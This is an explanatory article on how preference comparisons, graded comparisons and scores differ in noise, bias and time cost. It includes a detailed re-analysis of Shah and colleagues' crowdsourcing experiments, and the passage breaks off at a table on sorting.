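# Comparisons, graded comparisons and scores: the noise and time costs of measuring preference strength

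## What is the difference between choosing, grading a choice and giving a score?

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people what they want and recording the answers in a usable form. Pollsters, market researchers, health economists, election officials and companies that train AI systems on human judgments all do it. They can ask people to choose between two options, to say how much better the chosen option is, or to give each option a score. These formats differ in how much random error the answers contain, how long people take to give them, and whether they include information about preference strength.

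Preference strength is how much more a person values one option than another. Economists use a number, called utility, for how much a person values an option, so preference strength is the difference between two utilities. Suppose a town can pay for one project and asks its residents about three: mending the library roof, building a playground and painting a mural. Two residents may both put the roof first, but one would hardly mind getting the playground instead, while the other, who has seen rain drip onto the books for three winters, would mind a lot. A record of first choices doesn't show this difference.

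The town could put its question in any of these ways:

| Format | What the resident does | What the answer gives at best |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the roof over the playground | The order of two options |
| Ranking | Lists roof, playground, mural | The order of all the options |
| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst from a small set, usually of four | Most of the order |
| Graded comparison | Calls the roof "much better" than the playground | The order of two options and a rough size for the gap |
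| Score | Gives the roof 80 out of 100 | One option's place on a scale |
| Slider | Drags a marker along a line from "worthless" to "ideal" | The same as a score, in finer steps |
| Willingness to pay | Names $40 as the most they would give towards the roof | An amount of money |

In a comparison, a person must choose between two options without saying how strongly they prefer one. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs for k options, so three projects require three comparisons, five require ten, and ten require 45. Someone who answers pair by pair can give circular answers, preferring the roof to the playground, the playground to the mural and the mural to the roof. De Beuckelaer, Toonen and Davidov (2013) point out in *On the optimal number of scale points in graded paired comparisons* that this happens easily when people are indifferent but must pick anyway. A ranking cannot be circular. The resident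 sees all the projects together and, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, may look at any of them again and revise.

A best-worst choice among three options gives a full ranking. With a fourth project, such as bicycle racks, the two picks show which option is preferred in five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

Graded comparisons may use words or points. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, analysed 30 secretaries' paired comparisons of five brands of typewriter ribbon. The seven-step scale ran from strong preference for one ribbon, through no preference, to strong preference for the other. De Beuckelaer and colleagues had students divide a fixed number of points between two brands of bottled water, a method in which an odd total, such as seven, rules out a tie.

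People use scores and sliders to rate one option at a time. Willingness to pay can also be measured for a single option, but if a researcher asks what someone would pay to have one option instead of another, the answer measures the difference in value between the two. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked people how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one.

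### Orders and amounts

An ordinal answer gives only an order, while a cardinal answer gives an amount, such as a score out of 100 or a sum of money. How the amount can be used depends on its scale. The usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorts them by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry.

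On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the order is harmless. On an interval scale, you can change only the size of the unit and the position of the zero, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes preserve the ratios between differences, so a rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five on either thermometer, although 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Preference strength is a difference, so measuring it requires at least an interval scale but not a true zero.

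Scores form an interval scale only if the resident uses equal steps throughout. Suppose two residents rate projects as poor, fair, good, very good or excellent. The playground gets one "excellent" and one "poor", and the mural gets one "good" and one "fair". If the labels are coded 1 to 5, the playground wins with a mean of 3 against 2.5. But perhaps both residents feel that the step from poor to fair is three times as big as any other step. Then the right codes are 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the mural wins by 4.5 to 4, although neither resident has changed an answer. Stevens thought that averages of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he did not want to ban them because they often lead to useful results. Some statisticians dislike Stevens's whole classification of scales. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*,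 object that its users ignore old criticisms and decades of work in data analysis.

Whitfill and Slocum chose money to avoid the problem of unequal steps. Five dollars is five times one dollar, while 5 on a five-point scale need not be five times 1. Their reasoning holds only if each extra dollar matters equally to a person, however much that person is already spending. Dollar amounts are also hard to compare between people, since $10 from a pensioner may express a stronger preference than $10 from a surgeon. To put everyone on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's answers by the spread of those answers, but this also erases any real difference in how intensely people care overall.

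Graded comparisons put the gaps between options in order without measuring them. "Much better" means a larger gap than "slightly better", but not how much larger. This has led to two confusing uses of the word "ordinal". Agresti called graded comparisons "ordinal" because their categories have an order. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), two papers on reward models (programs that learn from human judgments to score an AI system's answers), also use the word for labels that run up to "significantly better". Whitfill and Slocum use it for a plain choice with no strength attached. One paper can therefore praise ordinal feedback and another prove it insufficient without any disagreement between them, so it helps to check what the annotators were asked.

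### From utilities to choices

People do not give the same answer every time. Thurstone's 1927 theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the observation that a person shown the same two handwriting samples on different occasions will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. He supposed that the impression each sample makes fluctuates around a typical value. Economists later turned this into the random-utility model. In McFadden's (1976) description of the model in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a person's feeling about an option at a given moment is the option's utility plus a random error, and the person picks whichever option feels best at that moment.

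Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write several formats in one notation, which makes the differences easy to see. With u for utility and A and B for two options:

- Score: u(A) + error
- Stated gap: u(A) − u(B) + error
- Comparison: only the sign, plus or minus, of u(A) − u(B) + error

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values and could carry up to 6.7 bits. The larger the errors in the answers, the less information they carry, and some experiments have found smaller errors in comparisons than in scores.

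To get from utilities to percentages one needs a shape for the error. Thurstone used the bell curve. In the simplest version of his model, Case V, the error has the same spread s for every option:

P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 · s) )

Φ stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and √2 appears because each option has its own error. The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the gap between two options from how often one is chosen over the other. If a resident picks the roof over the playground 82% of the time, the matching point on the bell curve is 0.92, and multiplying by √2 gives a gap of about 1.3 spreads between the two projects.

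The other standard formula takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it back to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo and forward to the training of language models. It replaces the bell curve with a very similar one that is easier to calculate with:

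P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If the mural has a utility of 0, the playground 0.5 and the roof 2, the resident picks the playground over the mural 1/(1 + e^−0.5) of the time, or about 62%. The roof's utility is 1.5 higher than the playground's, which gives 82%, and 2 higher than the mural's, which gives 88%. Adding ten to all three utilities would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the differences. Although the percentages don't add, the odds for roof over mural are the product of the other two odds: 1.65 to 1 for playground over mural, times 4.48 to 1 for roof over playground, is 7.39 to 1.

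Thurstone's formula, with its error scaled to match, gives 62%, 81% and 88% for the same utilities. Bradley (1982) reported in *Paired Comparisons* that the two models give very similar results in practice. He also showed that either model can estimate preferences between options that nobody has compared directly. In a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons, nobody had compared the third version with the fourth. Bradley used their comparisons with the other two to estimate that tasters would choose the third over the fourth about 62% of the time.

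Both formulas express utility in units of noise. If the resident's random error doubles and the three utilities stay the same, the percentages fall to 56%, 68% and 73%. A careless person with strong preferences can therefore produce the same pattern of choices as a careful person with weak ones. This is one reason researchers disagree about whether choice frequencies measure preference strength at all.

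Pooling different people's choices adds a further complication because, as McFadden points out, one wavering person and a crowd with fixed but different tastes lead to the same formula. An 82% majority for the roof might mean that every resident leans towards it, or that 82% are certain and 18% are certain of the opposite. Bradley gives an example with two judges tasting pork from pigs on three diets. One judge preferred the first diet in one of ten comparisons, the other in seven of ten. Together that makes eight out of twenty, which looks like a mild dislike that neither judge had.

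### Noise, bias and agreement

Per-answer noise is the random error in a single answer. Averaging reduces it, so the average of a hundred independent answers has a tenth of the random error of one answer. Bias is error that goes in the same direction each time, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If residents tend to favour whichever project comes first on the form, asking more residents only makes the town more confident in a wrong result. De Beuckelaer and colleagues guarded against this by randomising which brand came first in each pair, so that any effect of position would cancel out across people.

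Which format is better can depend on how many answers one plans to collect. Suppose one format has a noise of 10 points and a bias of 5, and another has a noise of 15 and no bias. With a single answer, the typical error is about 11 points for the biased format and 15 for the unbiased one. With five answers averaged, the two errors are about equal. With a hundred, the biased format is still off by about 5 points, while the unbiased one is off by 1.5.

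Scores have their own problem, miscalibration, in which people use the scale differently or one person's use of it drifts over time. A lenient resident may give 70 to a project that a strict resident values equally but scores at 50. If each resident adds or subtracts a fixed amount, that amount cancels out when the resident compares two projects, but it remains in the scores.

No format is completely free of bias and low precision, as Stevens said of scales at the end of his paper.

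Reliability is how closely repeated or independent sets of answers agree, and accuracy is how close the answers come to the truth. Reliability is much easier to measure because it takes only a second round of questions. De Beuckelaer and colleagues, for example, repeated the first pair of brands at the end and correlated the two answers. But a shared bias can make people agree perfectly on something false. In matters of taste there is no correct answer to check against, so studies of preferences often report reliability in place of accuracy.

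Agreement rates also depend on which options the researcher picked. In the Bradley-Terry example, a resident who compares the roof and the mural twice gives the same answer 79% of the time, but only 53% of the time for the playground and the mural. The resident is equally noisy in both comparisons, but values the playground and the mural more similarly. So a study that finds 53% agreement on repeated comparisons and a correlation of 0.8 between repeated scores has not yet shown that scores are more reliable.

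### What "quicker" can mean

Time per answer is the simplest measure of speed, and usually what people mean when they call comparisons quick. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers reported that adding a willingness to pay made each item take roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice.

Time per option covered is the total time divided by the number of options that the answers deal with. Suppose a comparison takes five seconds, a score takes eight, and the town has ten projects. Scoring them all takes 80 seconds, or eight per project. Comparing every pair takes 225 seconds, or 22.5 per project, which is almost three times as long even though each answer is quicker. The town could skip most pairs and use nine comparisons to link the ten projects in a chain. That would take only 4.5 seconds per project, but each link would depend on one noisy answer.

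The last measure is the time to reach a given accuracy, which is the time per answer multiplied by the number of answers needed to reduce the error to a chosen level. If the town needed three rounds of scores, taking 240 seconds in total, to match the accuracy of one full round of comparisons, the comparisons would be slightly faster after all. This is the measure that matters to someone with a fixed budget, but it is also the hardest to obtain because it requires knowing each format's noise as well as its speed.

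## Are comparisons less noisy than scores?

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured the noise and speed of comparisons and scores in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. Comparisons had a lower error rate and took less time in all seven.

Each experiment had 100 workers, whom the researchers assigned at random to a version with comparisons or a version with scores. The pay was 20 cents for either version. Workers needed at least 100 approved jobs behind them and an approval rate of 95% or more, and they had to answer every question. In the score version they did the following:

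- **Circles:** estimate how much of a box a circle fills (25 questions)
- **Ages:** guess the ages of ten people from photographs
- **Distances:** estimate the distance between two American cities, for 16 pairs of cities (workers in the US only)
- **Piano notes:** estimate the frequency of ten notes
- **Misspellings:** count the misspelled words in each of eight paragraphs
- **Search relevance:** rate how relevant 20 images are to the search "Internet"
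- **Taglines:** rate ten advertising taglines for a product

In the comparison version, workers saw the items in pairs and picked the bigger circle, the older person, the paragraph with more mistakes and so on.

To measure errors the same way in both versions, Shah and colleagues converted the scores into comparisons afterwards. If a worker guessed 34 for one photograph and 41 for the next, they treated this as choosing the second person as older. They counted a wrong order as an error and a tie as half an error. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

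| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Misspellings | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Search relevance | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

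The gap is largest for distances, where the scores order the pairs barely better than chance. Differences between lenient and strict workers can't explain this gap, because they cancel out when both answers come from the same worker.

Search relevance and taglines have no true answer, so "error" in those two rows means how often workers disagreed. Disagreement can reflect noise or real differences in taste. In a town split 82% to 18% over the roof and the playground, two residents picked at random will disagree about 30% of the time, even if every resident is certain. These two tasks are also the closest to asking for a preference, so the experiments are least informative about questions like the town's.

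### The data processing argument

It seems odd that comparisons could be more accurate than scores, because scores already contain an order. If a resident gives the roof 80 and the playground 60, the town can tell that the resident ranks the roof higher, but it can't recover the scores from the comparison.

Information theory has a formal version of this thought, the data processing inequality. Let X be the true values, Y the scores people give, and Z the comparisons someone computes from those scores. Then

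I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the amount of information, in bits, that one thing carries about another. Nothing one does to the scores can add information about the true values. It is tempting to conclude that asking for comparisons can never beat asking for scores.

The experiments don't contradict the inequality, which is a theorem about comparisons computed from scores already collected. The workers in the comparison version gave fresh answers instead. The inequality would apply to their answers only if people compared two photographs by silently estimating each person's age, with the same errors as in typed ages, and then naming the older person. The two versions would then have the same error rate, and any mistake in naming the older person would make the direct comparisons worse.

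Someone looking at two circles side by side can often see which is bigger without estimating the area of either. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare by scoring first. In a May 2015 preprint, they say more exactly that the argument mistakenly assumes comparisons and scores have the same kind of random error.

People may instead compare by silently scoring each option, then lose some detail when they have to type the score. A worker who thinks two people are 34 and 36 might enter 35 for both. That tie counts as half an error in the score version, but the same worker would pick the right person in the comparison version.

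Even a clear win for comparisons in this test wouldn't show that a comparison is less noisy than a single score, because a comparison converted from scores contains the errors of two scores. If each score has a random error of 10 points, the difference between them has an error of about 14 points (10 × √2). A direct comparison with an error of 12 points would beat the converted scores but still be noisier than either score alone. The 2015 preprint doesn't account for this and concludes that a comparison typically has less noise than a score. In the 2016 journal version, Shah and five co-authors claim only that a comparison has less than √2 times the noise of a score.

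The conversion also puts scores at a disadvantage, because it discards the sizes of the gaps between them. Shah and colleagues take those sizes into account with a theorem and a re-analysis of answers from groups of five workers.

### The figures changed

The journal version reports the same seven experiments with different error rates. The new figures were already in the preprint of May 2015, although Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in the conference version of the work, still described distance scores as significantly noisier than comparisons. Shah and his co-authors give no reason for the change where they present the new table. These are the later figures, with an added column that is explained below:

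| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Scores in the wrong order, ties left out (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% | 17% | 8% |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 17% |
| Distances | 17% | 20% | 17% |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 25% |
| Misspellings | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| Search relevance | 31% | 35% | – |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | – |

The most striking result of 2014 was for distances, with 17% for comparisons against 46% for scores, but the figure for scores is now 20%. For taglines, scores now do slightly better than comparisons, where before they did worse. The comparison figures changed only in the two tasks without a true answer, so perhaps the researchers changed how they counted disagreement.

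The distance figure in the later table is puzzling, even though that table was peer-reviewed. The re-analysis of five-worker groups has the same results in 2014 and 2016. In both, the pooled distance scores have a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the true distances. That corresponds to about 46% of pairs in the wrong order, which is much closer to the old error rate than to the new one. But a few absurd mileages could have distorted the averages, so this doesn't prove that the new figure is wrong.

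The later table includes standard deviations, and from these one can estimate how many of the converted scores were ties. If every answer counts as either 0 or 1, an error rate of m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). The direct comparisons fit this formula in all five tasks with a true answer. A tie counts as ½, which makes the spread smaller, so

share of ties = 4 × (m(1 − m) − SD²)

For circles, m is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.31, which gives 4 × (0.141 − 0.096), or about 18% ties. Each tie counts as half an error, so ties account for nine of the 17 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 13% ties for misspellings, 8% for piano notes, 6% for distances and almost none for ages.

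The last column of the table leaves out these half-errors, so it shows the error rate the scores would have had if the workers had settled every tie correctly. If workers compared two items just by silently scoring each one without rounding, direct comparisons could not have a lower error rate than this. For distances and misspellings their error rate is no lower, so rounding could explain their whole advantage over scores. For circles, ages and piano notes, it is still two to five points lower.

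Ties are a drawback of scoring, because a town that receives scores of 70 and 70 can't tell which option ranks higher. But losing that detail is a different problem from people getting the order wrong.

Some of the gaps may also be due to chance. Each version had only about 50 workers, and the table has no significance tests. If we treat every answer as independent, which makes the results look firmer than they are, the gap is about seven standard errors for circles and two to three for piano notes. For ages, distances and misspellings it is less than two, which chance could easily produce.

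Another advantage of the circle task is that the researchers drew new circles at random for each question, so on average neither version had harder pairs. For the other tasks, they don't say whether workers in the comparison version saw the same pairs that the researchers later formed from consecutive scores. If the pairs differed, one version could have been easier, because it is much easier to order a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old by age than two people in their thirties.

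There is good evidence that people are better at picking the bigger circle than at estimating areas, and fair evidence that comparisons have a similar advantage for piano notes. For taglines, the only task in which workers judged the quality of something like advertising copy, there is no sign that either method is better.

### How many answers did each worker give?

The times are for a whole task, so we can't tell which format is quicker per answer without knowing how many answers each version required. Ten photographs could make five separate pairs, or nine overlapping pairs that link all ten in a chain. With five pairs, the comparison group would finish in half the time even if each comparison took as long as a score.

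The 2014 times look suspiciously like this. For circles, ages, piano notes and search relevance, the comparison version took between 44% and 57% as long as the score version. The later table changes two of the times, from 144 seconds to 316 for comparing misspellings and from 305 seconds to 144 for scoring distances. Because 144 appears in both tables but in different cells, someone may have mixed up the two cells in 2014. With these changes, six of the seven ratios lie between 44% and 60%, and only taglines are clearly higher, at 73%.

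Here are the later times divided by the number of answers, under each assumption about the pairs. Circles are missing because 25 doesn't divide evenly into pairs.

| Task | Seconds per score | Seconds per comparison, separate pairs | Seconds per comparison, overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Distances | 9.0 | 10.5 | 5.6 |
| Piano notes | 13.4 | 13.2 | 7.3 |
| Misspellings | 65.6 | 79.0 | 45.1 |
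| Search relevance | 9.3 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Taglines | 34.2 | 50.2 | 27.9 |

Comparisons were quicker than scores in every task when the pairs overlapped. With separate pairs, they were no quicker in most tasks and much slower for taglines.

Neither the 2014 appendix nor the journal version gives the number of pairs, but both contain clues. The re-analysis of five-worker groups could put the items on one scale only if the comparisons linked them all, directly or through other items. Shah and colleagues left out the age task because its comparisons did not link all ten photographs. Five separate pairs would not link them all, but neither would some larger sets of pairs.

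They did include distances, piano notes and misspellings, so the comparisons in those tasks must have linked all the items. If all workers saw the same pairs, each would have needed at least nine comparisons to link ten notes, almost as many as the ten scores. Comparisons would then have been between 31% and 45% quicker per answer in these three tasks. But if different workers saw different pairs, each could have made only five comparisons, and the links would have appeared when the researchers pooled the answers. The appendix describes all the tasks in an experiment as having the same set of questions, which suggests but doesn't prove that everyone saw the same pairs. According to the journal version, the full data and the screens that workers saw are on Shah's website, so someone could check by counting the comparisons each worker made.

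The flat payment may have affected both time and accuracy. At the later median times, workers who scored misspellings earned about $1.40 an hour, while those who compared them earned about $2.30. The scorers had more reason to hurry, and hurrying would have made their answers noisier and the time difference smaller.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

The 2015 and 2016 papers report the same seven experiments as the 2014 paper, so any findings they share with it are not replications. Shah and his co-authors did collect new answers about circles, ages and distances, from 140 workers for each task, but they did so to learn which pairs are best to compare and didn't ask for scores.

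No one seems to have published an independent repeat of the seven tasks. In *Enhancing Collective Estimates by Aggregating Cardinal and Ordinal Inputs*, Kemmer, Yoo and colleagues used a similar task, in which people judged the number of dots in images both by ranking the images and by giving numbers. The true number of dots is known, so researchers can check both kinds of answer against it. However, Kemmer and colleagues studied whether combining the two kinds improves a group's estimates, not which kind is less noisy.

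## Why would a score be noisier than a comparison?

Scoring an option takes two steps: deciding how much one values it, and turning that value into a number. A comparison doesn't need the second step, which could explain why the crowd workers ordered circles better by comparing them than by estimating their areas. A simple formula separates the errors that a score can contain:

score = offset + stretch × utility + random error

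The offset is how high or low someone's scores run in general. The stretch is how many points they use for one unit of utility. Suppose two residents, Ana and Ben, value the town's three projects equally but use a ten-point scale differently. Leaving out random error for now, they give these scores:

| Project | Utility | Ana (6 + 2 × utility) | Ben (1 + 4 × utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mural | 0 | 6 | 1 |
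| Playground | 0.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Roof | 2 | 10 | 9 |

If Ana scores only the mural and Ben scores only the playground, the mural wins by 6 to 3, although both of them prefer the playground. When one person scores both, subtraction removes the offset:

score(playground) − score(mural) = stretch × difference in utility + error₁ − error₂

The stretch still affects the gap between each person's scores. Ana's gap is one point and Ben's is two, so Ben's opinion counts double in an average of their scores. A comparison removes the stretch as well, because the stretch changes the size of the gap but not which project is ahead. Offsets cancel within each person's gap, so they give comparisons an advantage only when different people score different options, or when someone becomes stricter halfway through the form.

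Independent random errors don't cancel when one score is subtracted from another. If each score has variance σ², the difference has variance 2σ², which is where the √2 in the discussion of the crowd experiments came from. With a random error of one point per score, Ana would put the playground and the mural in the wrong order 24% of the time. If she compared them directly with a total error of one point, she would get the order wrong 16% of the time. Ben's scores would give the wrong order only 8% of the time, because he spreads the projects further apart.

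A direct comparison may not have the smaller error. In Thurstone's Case V its variance is again 2σ², even though people see both options together. But if the errors for the two options have a positive correlation ρ, the variance falls to 2σ²(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.5 a comparison is as noisy as a single score. For example, a bad mood might make both projects look worse. This shared error cancels in a direct comparison. It also cancels between two scores if Ana gives both in the same mood, but not if she gives them a week apart.

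### Limits on absolute judgement

People are bad at judging one thing on its own. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collects experiments in which people labelled a single sound, taste or length with nothing to compare it to. In one of them, listeners assigned numbers to tones between 100 and 8,000 hertz and learned the right answer after each one. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three, rarely did with four, and often did with five or more. However many tones there were, the answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, enough to tell about six tones apart.

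The average limit across the sensations Miller covered was 2.6 bits, or six to seven categories. At that limit, most of the 6.7 bits that a score from 0 to 100 could carry would be wasted. One experiment tested this by asking people to judge positions between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the positions the experimenters were showing. The limit was about 3.25 bits in both cases.

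People can tell more things apart when those things differ in several ways. When tones varied in six respects, including pitch, loudness and duration, and listeners rated each respect separately, they could distinguish about 150 kinds. People should therefore have no trouble telling a library roof from a mural. But a score reduces all their differences to one scale from bad to good, so the limit for things that differ in only one way may apply again. Miller's experiments can't settle this, because they tested judgments that had right answers and didn't measure what people liked.

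The senses do not cause the limit. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment in which people could tell two neighbouring stimuli apart almost perfectly when there were no others, but did much worse on the same two within a larger set. In another experiment, people identified tones hardly any better when the tones were spaced further apart. An older theory, by Durlach and Braida, attributes this to noise in hearing the tone and noise in placing it within the range of recent tones. Placing a tone gets harder as the range grows, and someone who compares two tones directly may be able to skip that step.

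Stewart and colleagues go further and propose that people don't use lasting memories of absolute magnitudes for this task. Instead, a listener judges how far each tone is from the previous one, then uses that difference and the previous tone's correct label to choose an answer. On this account, scoring is a comparison plus some extra work. The experimenters gave feedback after each answer, so listeners could base the next one on a correct label. Residents who score projects get no feedback, so anyone who scored purely in this way would carry each error into the next score.

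The order of the items affects scores as we would expect if people relied on recent items when judging. Listeners judge a tone's loudness as closer to that of the previous tone than it really is, and as slightly further from the tones before that. Numbers can also act as anchors. In one experiment, people followed the usual procedure with no stimuli and guessed, and their guesses moved towards the number they had just been told was correct. Stewart, Brown and Chater's *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli* also found strong order effects when people sorted items into categories.

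Such effects bias the scores if every resident scores the projects in the same order. Giving each resident a random order turns this bias largely into noise. Such effects also occur in comparisons, since judgements of relative intensity lean towards the preceding item too.

Psychologists disagree about whether people score an item by comparing it with the last one. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the model predicts people's answers but not how long they take. They also found that people were more accurate after a large jump from one stimulus to the next, which the model did not reproduce well. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that with better parameter estimates the model does predict this gain in accuracy, though it still underestimates it. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two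 later experiments as evidence against the account. The case for comparisons doesn't depend on the outcome, because it needs only the older finding that people can discriminate pairs much better than they can label single items.

Scores might also be noisier when people judge by feeling. Pham, Faraji-Rad and colleagues (2015), in *Affect as an ordinal system of utility assessment*, argue that such judgements are more about order than amount. In the first of their six studies, 539 people said whether they would rather rank or rate things on two qualities, such as how tasty six dishes were and how easy they would be to make. They tended to prefer ranking for the quality that depended more on feelings. In another study, engaging people's feelings made them more confident in their rankings but not in their ratings. These results give the idea some support, but people can prefer a format, and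 feel sure of their answers in it, without being more accurate.

### Errors that comparisons add

Shah and colleagues use a comparison model in which the order of the two options makes no difference. Suppose instead that being listed first adds 0.5 units to an option's utility. In the Bradley-Terry model, a resident who would otherwise pick the playground over the mural 62% of the time picks it 73% of the time when it is listed first and 50% when it is listed second. If the form always lists the mural first, the two projects look equally popular. Alternating the order brings the average back to about 62%.

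Noise alone can also produce circular answers. With the chances from the earlier example (82% for roof over playground, 62% for playground over mural, 88% for roof over mural), a resident who answers all three questions independently will give circular answers about 12% of the time. If the three projects were equally good, the chance would be 25%. The model makes both directions of the circle equally likely, so if residents' circles keep running in the same direction, something other than random error is causing them. Scores can never be circular, but this doesn't make the people who give them more consistent. Their inconsistency shows up only when they score the same projects again.

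A more serious problem is that seeing two options together can change what people pay attention to. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one. Those who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

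Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. The number of entries starts to matter when there is another number next to it. The same thing happened with two job candidates, one with better grades and one who had written more programs in the computer language the job required. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries that students offered:

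| | Better grades | More programs |
|---|---|---|
| Seen separately | $32,700 | $26,800 |
| Seen together | $31,200 | $33,200 |

Hsee also made the reversal disappear in a study with 202 students. One CD player had less distortion and the other held more discs. Students who saw both offered more for the one with less distortion, and those who saw only one offered more for the one that held more discs. But when Hsee told students the best and worst distortion figures on the market, they offered more for the player with less distortion whether they saw one player or both. A town that wants scores could likewise tell residents what a typical project costs or how many people usually benefit.

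Everyone in these studies named a price, whether they saw one option or two, so the effect comes from seeing the options side by side, not from choosing between them. It can also affect scores when three projects appear on one page. Comparisons can't avoid it because they require people to consider the options together.

It isn't obvious which answers are mistaken. Seeing both dictionaries gives a buyer information, but Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) points out that the larger dictionary may well be worse, because it is less portable and takes longer to search. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged two settlements of a dispute between neighbours. One gave them $600 and their neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people saw both settlements together, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable,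 but when they saw them one at a time, 71% rated the equal one as more acceptable. People have to live with the option they choose on its own, which is a reason not to assume that the side-by-side answer is the true preference.

### Can scores help when people use scales in unknown ways?

Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that keeping only the order of people's scores loses useful information, however badly they use the scale. Keeping only the order can seem safest when someone's offset and stretch are unknown, because correcting for them takes several answers per person and can do harm when there are few. For example, a conference reviewer who happens to get weak papers looks strict. The chair of a 2012 machine learning conference tried to adjust for reviewers' habits and found the results "significantly harmful".

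In their basic case, two raters each score one of two options, and chance decides who gets which. Each rater would give the better option a higher score than the worse one, but their scales may otherwise be as different as one likes. The order of each rater's scores is useless here, because each has given only one, so a rule that uses only rankings has to guess. Wang and Shah's rule usually picks the option with the higher score, and does so more often when the gap d between the two scores is larger. One version is:

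P(pick the higher score) = ½ + ½ × d / (1 + d)

Suppose Ana scores either the playground or the mural, and Ben scores the other. If Ana scores the playground, it leads 7 to 1, and the rule picks it 93% of the time. If Ben scores it, it trails 3 to 6, and the rule picks it 12.5% of the time. The two cases are equally likely, so the rule correctly picks the playground about 53% of the time. Always picking the project with the higher score would be right half the time.

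The proof is short. Call the better option A and the other B, and write f and g for the two raters' scores. A's lead is f(A) − g(B) in one assignment and g(A) − f(B) in the other. Together these come to

[f(A) − f(B)] + [g(A) − g(B)]

which is positive, because both raters score A above B. If A trails in one assignment, it must therefore lead by more in the other. The rule puts more trust in larger leads, so it is right more than half the time.

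A rule for picking the better of two items from different raters' scores has to involve chance if it is to beat guessing whatever scales the raters use. Always picking the item with the higher score does no better than guessing if one rater's scores are all above the other's. Any other fixed rule must pick the lower-scored item for some pairs of scores, which is the wrong choice when both raters use the same scale. Averaging many raters' scores doesn't solve the problem, because one rater with an enormous offset can decide the result. Wang and Shah instead pair up the raters, apply their randomized rule to each pair and take a majority vote.

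They extend the idea to longer lists, where each rater scores a random pair. Their method first builds a ranking from the order within each rater's pair. It then uses the rule to decide whether to swap neighbours in that ranking whose order is still undecided. If every true ranking is equally likely beforehand, this method is more likely to recover the whole ranking than any method that uses the orders alone.

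The improvement over guessing can be tiny. If Ana added another 100 points to all her scores, the rule would be right only 50.01% of the time. In a simulation with one biased rater, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. When both raters were perfectly calibrated, it made 25% fewer, although picking the higher score would have made none. The guarantee also depends on the random assignment. If Ben always scored the playground and Ana always scored the mural, the rule would pick the playground only 12.5% of the time.

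Random error doesn't break the guarantee for two options if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution. But Wang and Shah's analysis derives rankings from the same judgements as the scores, so it doesn't cover the possibility that people make fewer mistakes when they compare. They set aside quick crowd tasks, where scores may contradict rankings and ranking is often faster, and had in mind work such as peer review, where people spend a long time on each item. Their result is a good reason to keep scores that a town already has, especially when no resident has seen both projects. If the town can still ask questions, one resident who sees both projects and compares them without error would be enough to determine the order, whatever the offset or stretch in their scores.

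## Are comparisons still quicker when the whole job is counted?

As the number of options grows, comparing every pair takes far more answers than scoring each option once. Sorting takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. A resident can put two projects in order, then place each new one by comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Each comparison halves the number of places left, so the total for n projects grows roughly as n log₂ n.

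| Options | Scores | Comparisons when sorting, at most | Comparisons for every pair |
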